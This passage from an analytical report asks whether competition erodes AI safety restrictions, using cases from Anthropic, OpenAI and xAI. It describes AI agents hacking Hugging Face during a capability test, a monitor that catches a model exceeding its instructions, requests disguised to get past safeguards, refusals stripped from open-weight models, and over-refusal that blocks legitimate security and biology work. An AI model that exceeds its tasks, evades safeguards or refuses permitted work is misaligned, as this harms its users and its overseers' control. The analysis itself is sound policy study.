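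Only some of the pressure on Anthropic came from competition. Public protest made it reveal the hidden limit, and the government's intervention led to the stricter July classifier. That change went against what customers wanted, and Anthropic could make it partly because of its lead. Even after losing 10.7 points, Fable 5 ranked first in Mercor's software test. This fits the race model, in which a leader far enough ahead can take more precautions without losing its place.

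The cause of the later loosening is less clear. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, before customers had time to leave, and it needed new rules and retrained classifiers to do so. But it also had reason to worry about losing business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes developers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. People who use a routing service can switch models easily, so they may be quicker to leave than most. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards", and it cut prices in September and November. Competition may well have made Anthropic loosen the filters sooner, but it would probably have made the August and September changes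 eventually even without rivals.

Competition can also give a company a reason to add restrictions. The limits on AI development and distillation made Fable 5 less useful to people building rival models, so Anthropic could benefit commercially from the limits even if it introduced them only for safety.

The change that comes closest to competition loosening a restriction concerned data storage. At launch, Anthropic's policy was to keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this policy but kept using other Claude models under agreements that no data would be stored. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement policy under which business customers store the data on their own systems and, by default, carry out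 any human review themselves.

That replacement was due to arrive in stages from the autumn. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data stored, giving up a protection that it had called necessary in June. The risk was probably small if those customers were established companies. Still, Anthropic removed the safeguard after a major customer resisted it and before the replacement was available. The evidence doesn't show that a rival caused the change, since the looser products that Microsoft kept using included Anthropic's own.

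## What other AI companies did with their restrictions

OpenAI was handing suspected hacking requests to a weaker model before Fable 5's filters did. It began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding assistant. Since then it has made its hacking filters stricter for the public and looser for people whose identity it has checked. It also dropped a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tightened the restrictions on its image tools after a scandal. Companies' promises about when they will hold back a model have weakened more clearly than the restrictions inside their products.

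### Rerouted requests in Codex

OpenAI's classifiers look for signs of hacking in Codex traffic and pass suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI said it expected this to affect only "a very small portion of traffic", but warned that the classifiers could also catch legitimate security work and, occasionally, unrelated work.

The early checks applied to whole accounts. If two of a developer's 200 weekly requests looked like hacking, a check on the account could send all 200 to the older model, while a check on each request would send only those two. Even if the checks affected a tiny share of all traffic, a few developers could still lose a lot, as biology students using Fable 5 did. Developers could get the newer model back by proving their identity, and OpenAI planned to switch to checking single requests in most cases.

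At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program told users about the switch. OpenAI promised notices in its other versions within days, so the missing notices look like an unfinished feature, unlike the limit on AI development that Anthropic hid on purpose. Users can report a mistaken switch with a feedback command. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports it gets, though a count would help outsiders judge how often the classifiers are wrong.

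### Looser access for vetted defenders

A request to find weaknesses in a piece of software could come from its owner or from a thief, and the wording may not show which. OpenAI responded to this problem with a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched on February 5. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI conceded that restrictions had long created friction for good-faith work, and added that other providers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

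OpenAI's argument about rivals here was that withholding a capable model from defenders protects nobody if attackers will soon have one anyway. OpenAI did not refer to losing customers to those rivals, and its reasoning would be the same if a charity were giving the other models away.

By May OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack and offered a scanner that finds vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive, wrote the attack and ran it against the site.

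In August OpenAI reorganised the upper levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained for security work. The newest of these was GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack:

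| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters added only half a percentage point, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses nearly all such requests. The test left out ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in, so Blue may still be useful for that.

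The jump to 95% also doesn't show that false positives fell by that much, because some of the requests could be harmful. In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored in Chrome. A security tester might use the tool to show a client what could be stolen, but a thief might also use it to steal the cookies.

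The loss of protection therefore depends on how well the company vets applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. If vetting rejects 95% of the attackers and 20% of the defenders, 5 attackers and 7,920 defenders get in. A filter that reads only the request can't distinguish between an attacker and a defender who ask for the same thing, but vetting uses information from outside the request. In that respect, it is more like a better classifier than a higher threshold. OpenAI's announcements don't include the share of applicants it rejects or the amount of misuse it finds among those it approves, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

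Approved accounts are also a target for thieves. OpenAI required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys from September 1, and it urged members who use Codex to let an automated reviewer check risky actions. OpenAI thus tightened some restrictions on these members while loosening another.

Cyber defenders wanted looser access to AI models. Many had met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. The clearest example came after OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July during a test of the agents' abilities. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident, a problem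 he thought Daybreak Blue would fix. If he is right, a restriction meant to prevent hacking hindered the people responding to it, which also affected everyone whose data they were trying to protect.

### Stricter filters on Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after it announced a delay to its next model, Astra. The release loosened what vetted people could do with the weaker model while OpenAI worked on restrictions for the stronger one. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for hacking ability but thought Astra might be "Critical", its top rating, and later confirmed that it was. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

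Those restrictions made Astra stricter than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's set of hacking requests disguised to get past safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI warned that at launch the safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version won't write even a demonstration attack. Vetted defenders had to wait for the advanced features, which only a small group of testers got at first.

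Astra also has a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The monitor can interrupt work that has no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, so a company that runs Astra overnight could find in the morning that the task had stopped at midnight.

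Outside hacking, Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which gives no rates. Changing the threshold for refusal couldn't achieve both, so the model must have become better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, at least on the requests OpenAI tested.

It is hard to tell from such figures whether AI models in general refuse more or less than they did a year ago. In OpenAI's own tests, each new GPT Cyber model completed advanced hacking requests more often than the one before, but Astra refused disguised hacking requests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. An independent tester could put the same harmless and harmful questions to every new model through the finished product, then publish how often each model refuses the harmless ones and answers the harmful ones. It would also help to ask users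 to rate the refusals, because a simple count treats them all alike. A developer who asks for an attack and gets a useful scanner may be much less annoyed than one who gets an error message.

### Erotica, violence and teenagers in ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults generate erotica in ChatGPT. The erosion argument predicts such a change. TechSpot pointed out that xAI's chatbot, Grok, already had a "Spicy" mode and looser rules. People who wanted erotica could use Grok instead.

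OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from those three groups. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first. It also wanted to concentrate on other products. When it announced an earlier delay, OpenAI said it still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

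Investors were among those who objected, even though they would have shared in any profit from the mode. They may have judged that a scandal would cost more than the extra subscribers would bring in.

OpenAI has tightened other rules. Since January 2026 it has estimated users' ages from signals such as their behaviour and given a more restricted version of ChatGPT to those it thinks are under 18. On October 30 it announced that teenagers would no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless. For everyone, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including how attackers got their weapons. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking".

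Age estimation also produces false positives. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly identifies 90 of them but also flags 3% of the 900 adults. Then 27 of the 117 people in the teenage version, or 23%, are adults. They can leave by confirming their age through an outside company, which takes time and means giving up some privacy. OpenAI lets vetted professionals past its hacking filters but offers no similar exemption to a criminologist who studies mass attacks, which adds to the burden of the restriction. If the details are available elsewhere online, the restriction probably also protects people less, since a determined attacker can find them with a search engine.

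Constantin also reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company has faced a growing number of lawsuits over users' deaths, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These lawsuits are a more likely reason for the October rules than anything a rival did.

### Grok's image tools

In early January 2026, users of Grok were producing sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Researchers had counted thousands of such images an hour, according to Nolan (2026). On January 9, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. This took the feature away from most users without changing what subscribers could make, and it gave people a reason to subscribe. xAI said it wanted to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool.

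The company went further on January 14, announcing that nobody, including subscribers, could use the Grok account on X to edit pictures of real people into bikinis or similar clothing. It also blocked the generation of such images, but only where they are illegal, according to DW. The Washington Times (2026) noted that several reports the next day suggested the editing ban was not yet working.

xAI banned generating images in some countries but allowed it in others. Grok had largely the same competitors in both groups of countries, so competition can't explain the difference, but the law can. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* reports that British ministers had also warned that X, the social network that hosts Grok, could face heavy fines or a complete block. X would lose far more from being blocked in a whole country than from losing the users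 who wanted these images.

Grok's earlier looseness is still relevant to the argument that competition erodes restrictions. xAI had marketed a "Spicy" mode, so it evidently expected some customers to prefer a less restricted product. But there is no sign that it once had strict filters and dropped them to keep up with a competitor.

### Promises about when to hold a model back

A company's promise to delay a dangerous model protects people other than its customers and doesn't affect what customers can do with the models they already have. A rival's behaviour can lead the company to weaken that promise even if no customers leave.

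Anthropic's February 2026 policy explicitly makes its caution depend on its lead. The company commits to delaying development and release as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as Axios quotes it. The race model describes a similar relationship: halving the leading team's lead halves the precaution it can take and still stay ahead.

A 2025 clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what a rival releases. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it released Astra, and said that its safeguards met its own standard without an adjustment. The clause may not have applied anyway. By June, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models at hacking, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, but Astra was probably well ahead of those systems.

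The Future of Life Institute's July report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. The institute asked Anthropic to reverse its February change and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers.

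The institute's seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, the best overall grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that many of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI and that the institute campaigns for strict rules, which is a reason to treat the grades as opinions. The weakened promises are easier to check because the companies publish their policies.

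According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that others could verify. Neither company commits to acting first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger or end a pause.

### OpenAI's delay to Astra

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI acted more strictly than its promises might suggest. On August 7 it said that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told the White House voluntarily, whereas in June the White House had asked it to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

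OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. With the same computing power, a company that monitors can therefore do only $1/1.2$, or about 83%, as much of that work as one that doesn't. A spokesperson told The Register that customers won't pay for this directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

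These delays count against the simplest version of the race argument, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale and the delays gave it more time without a new competitor. But OpenAI had just had a public failure, and a second one could have brought government restrictions like those that took Fable 5 off the market in June, so OpenAI may have been protecting its ability to sell anything. The delays also lasted only weeks, so they don't show what OpenAI would do if safety required it to wait a year while rivals pulled ahead.

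OpenAI seems to doubt that companies can keep this up alone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, though they also credited competition with driving progress. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that their post describes the training pause as a competitive disadvantage and warns that a company that holds back alone can lose ground.

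### Whether customers moved to looser products

Customers have moved to open-weight models, whose restrictions are easier to remove. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of AI models, the four most-used models in the week before June 16, 2026, all came from Chinese companies (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). A month later, the top five models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

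Price is a much more obvious explanation than restrictions. A million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 93% less than the $50 charged for Fable 5. Buyers who spoke to Axios complained that the leading American models were too expensive, and nobody quoted in the article mentioned refusals. One buyer, Mozilla's technology chief Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

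OpenRouter's ranking also overstates the move because it counts tokens. At those prices, a dollar buys about 14 times as much output from DeepSeek as from Fable 5. If developers divided their spending equally between the two, DeepSeek would produce about 93% of the tokens. OpenRouter also attracts people who like to compare models and switch, and its ranking leaves out the many companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

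Customers may also have wanted an open-weight model for two reasons unrelated to filters. The US government took Fable 5 away from everyone on June 12, so some customers may have wanted a model that nobody could withdraw. Businesses can also run an open-weight model on their own computers and adapt it to their needs, which is useful even to a company that doesn't object to any of the filters.

OpenRouter could separate the effect of restrictions from the effect of price by looking at what people asked about. Price gives customers the same reason to leave whatever they ask about, while a filter drives away mainly the people it blocks. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August and cut its prices in September. If biologists came back to Fable 5 in the few weeks between and accountants didn't, the looser filter was probably the reason.

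Without such a comparison, the evidence about filters consists mostly of complaints. A user who posted *Urgent Feedback* on a Google forum wrote that Gemini's safety rules had made its fiction "robotic" and that many writers were leaving for DeepSeek or open-source models. This is the third premise of the erosion argument, but the post contains no figures, and one writer can't know what most others did. The report that developers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, is slightly better evidence because it came from the head of a company that routes their requests.

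The best-documented case of a customer leaving over restrictions is the US Defense Department's break with Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reported that the department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for use on classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement gives the military wide scope. Anthropic kept its limits, and in the following days Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts. The refusal may have won it some customers, although an app can also climb the charts because it is in the news.

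### Which changes meet the conditions for competitive erosion

The four conditions fit product restrictions best, but they can also apply to promises if a company's fear of losing its lead is treated like a fear of losing customers.

| Case | Was a looser rival available? | Did customers leave, or did the company fear losing ground? | Did it loosen because of a rival? | Did protection fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
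| OpenAI's access for vetted defenders | Probably, open-weight models | Defenders complained; departures unknown | Partly, but to help defenders keep up | Unknown |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | Yes, Grok | No evidence | No, OpenAI shelved it | No |
| Grok's image tools | Unclear | No evidence | No, xAI tightened them | No |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Yes, according to OpenAI's critics | Yes, the Defense Department left | No, Anthropic kept them | No |
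| Anthropic's promise to delay | Yes, less cautious developers | Yes, the policy refers to its lead | Very likely | The promise is weaker; the effect on releases is unknown |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Possibly | The clause refers to rivals' releases | No known use | No known effect |

Anthropic's promise comes closest to showing that competition loosened a restriction, because its wording ties the company's caution to its position relative to rivals. A public statement like this can establish a cause. It is not known whether Anthropic has since released a model that the old policy would have held back. If it never does, the change will have weakened its promise without affecting which models it released.

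The table follows one seller at a time, so it misses the effect of users switching between sellers. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people use an image generator with a strict filter and 200 use one without. If 300 people switch to the unfiltered one, the share using a filter falls from 80% to 50%, though neither company has changed anything. Open-weight models make it easier to avoid restrictions, since users can remove refusals themselves, as Yoon and colleagues did with four such models. In reply to criticism from the Future of Life Institute, Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, said that businesses can also add whatever safety controls they need. A business that would suffer from its own mistakes has good reason to add them, but someone who downloads a model to make sexual images of a classmate has no such reason.
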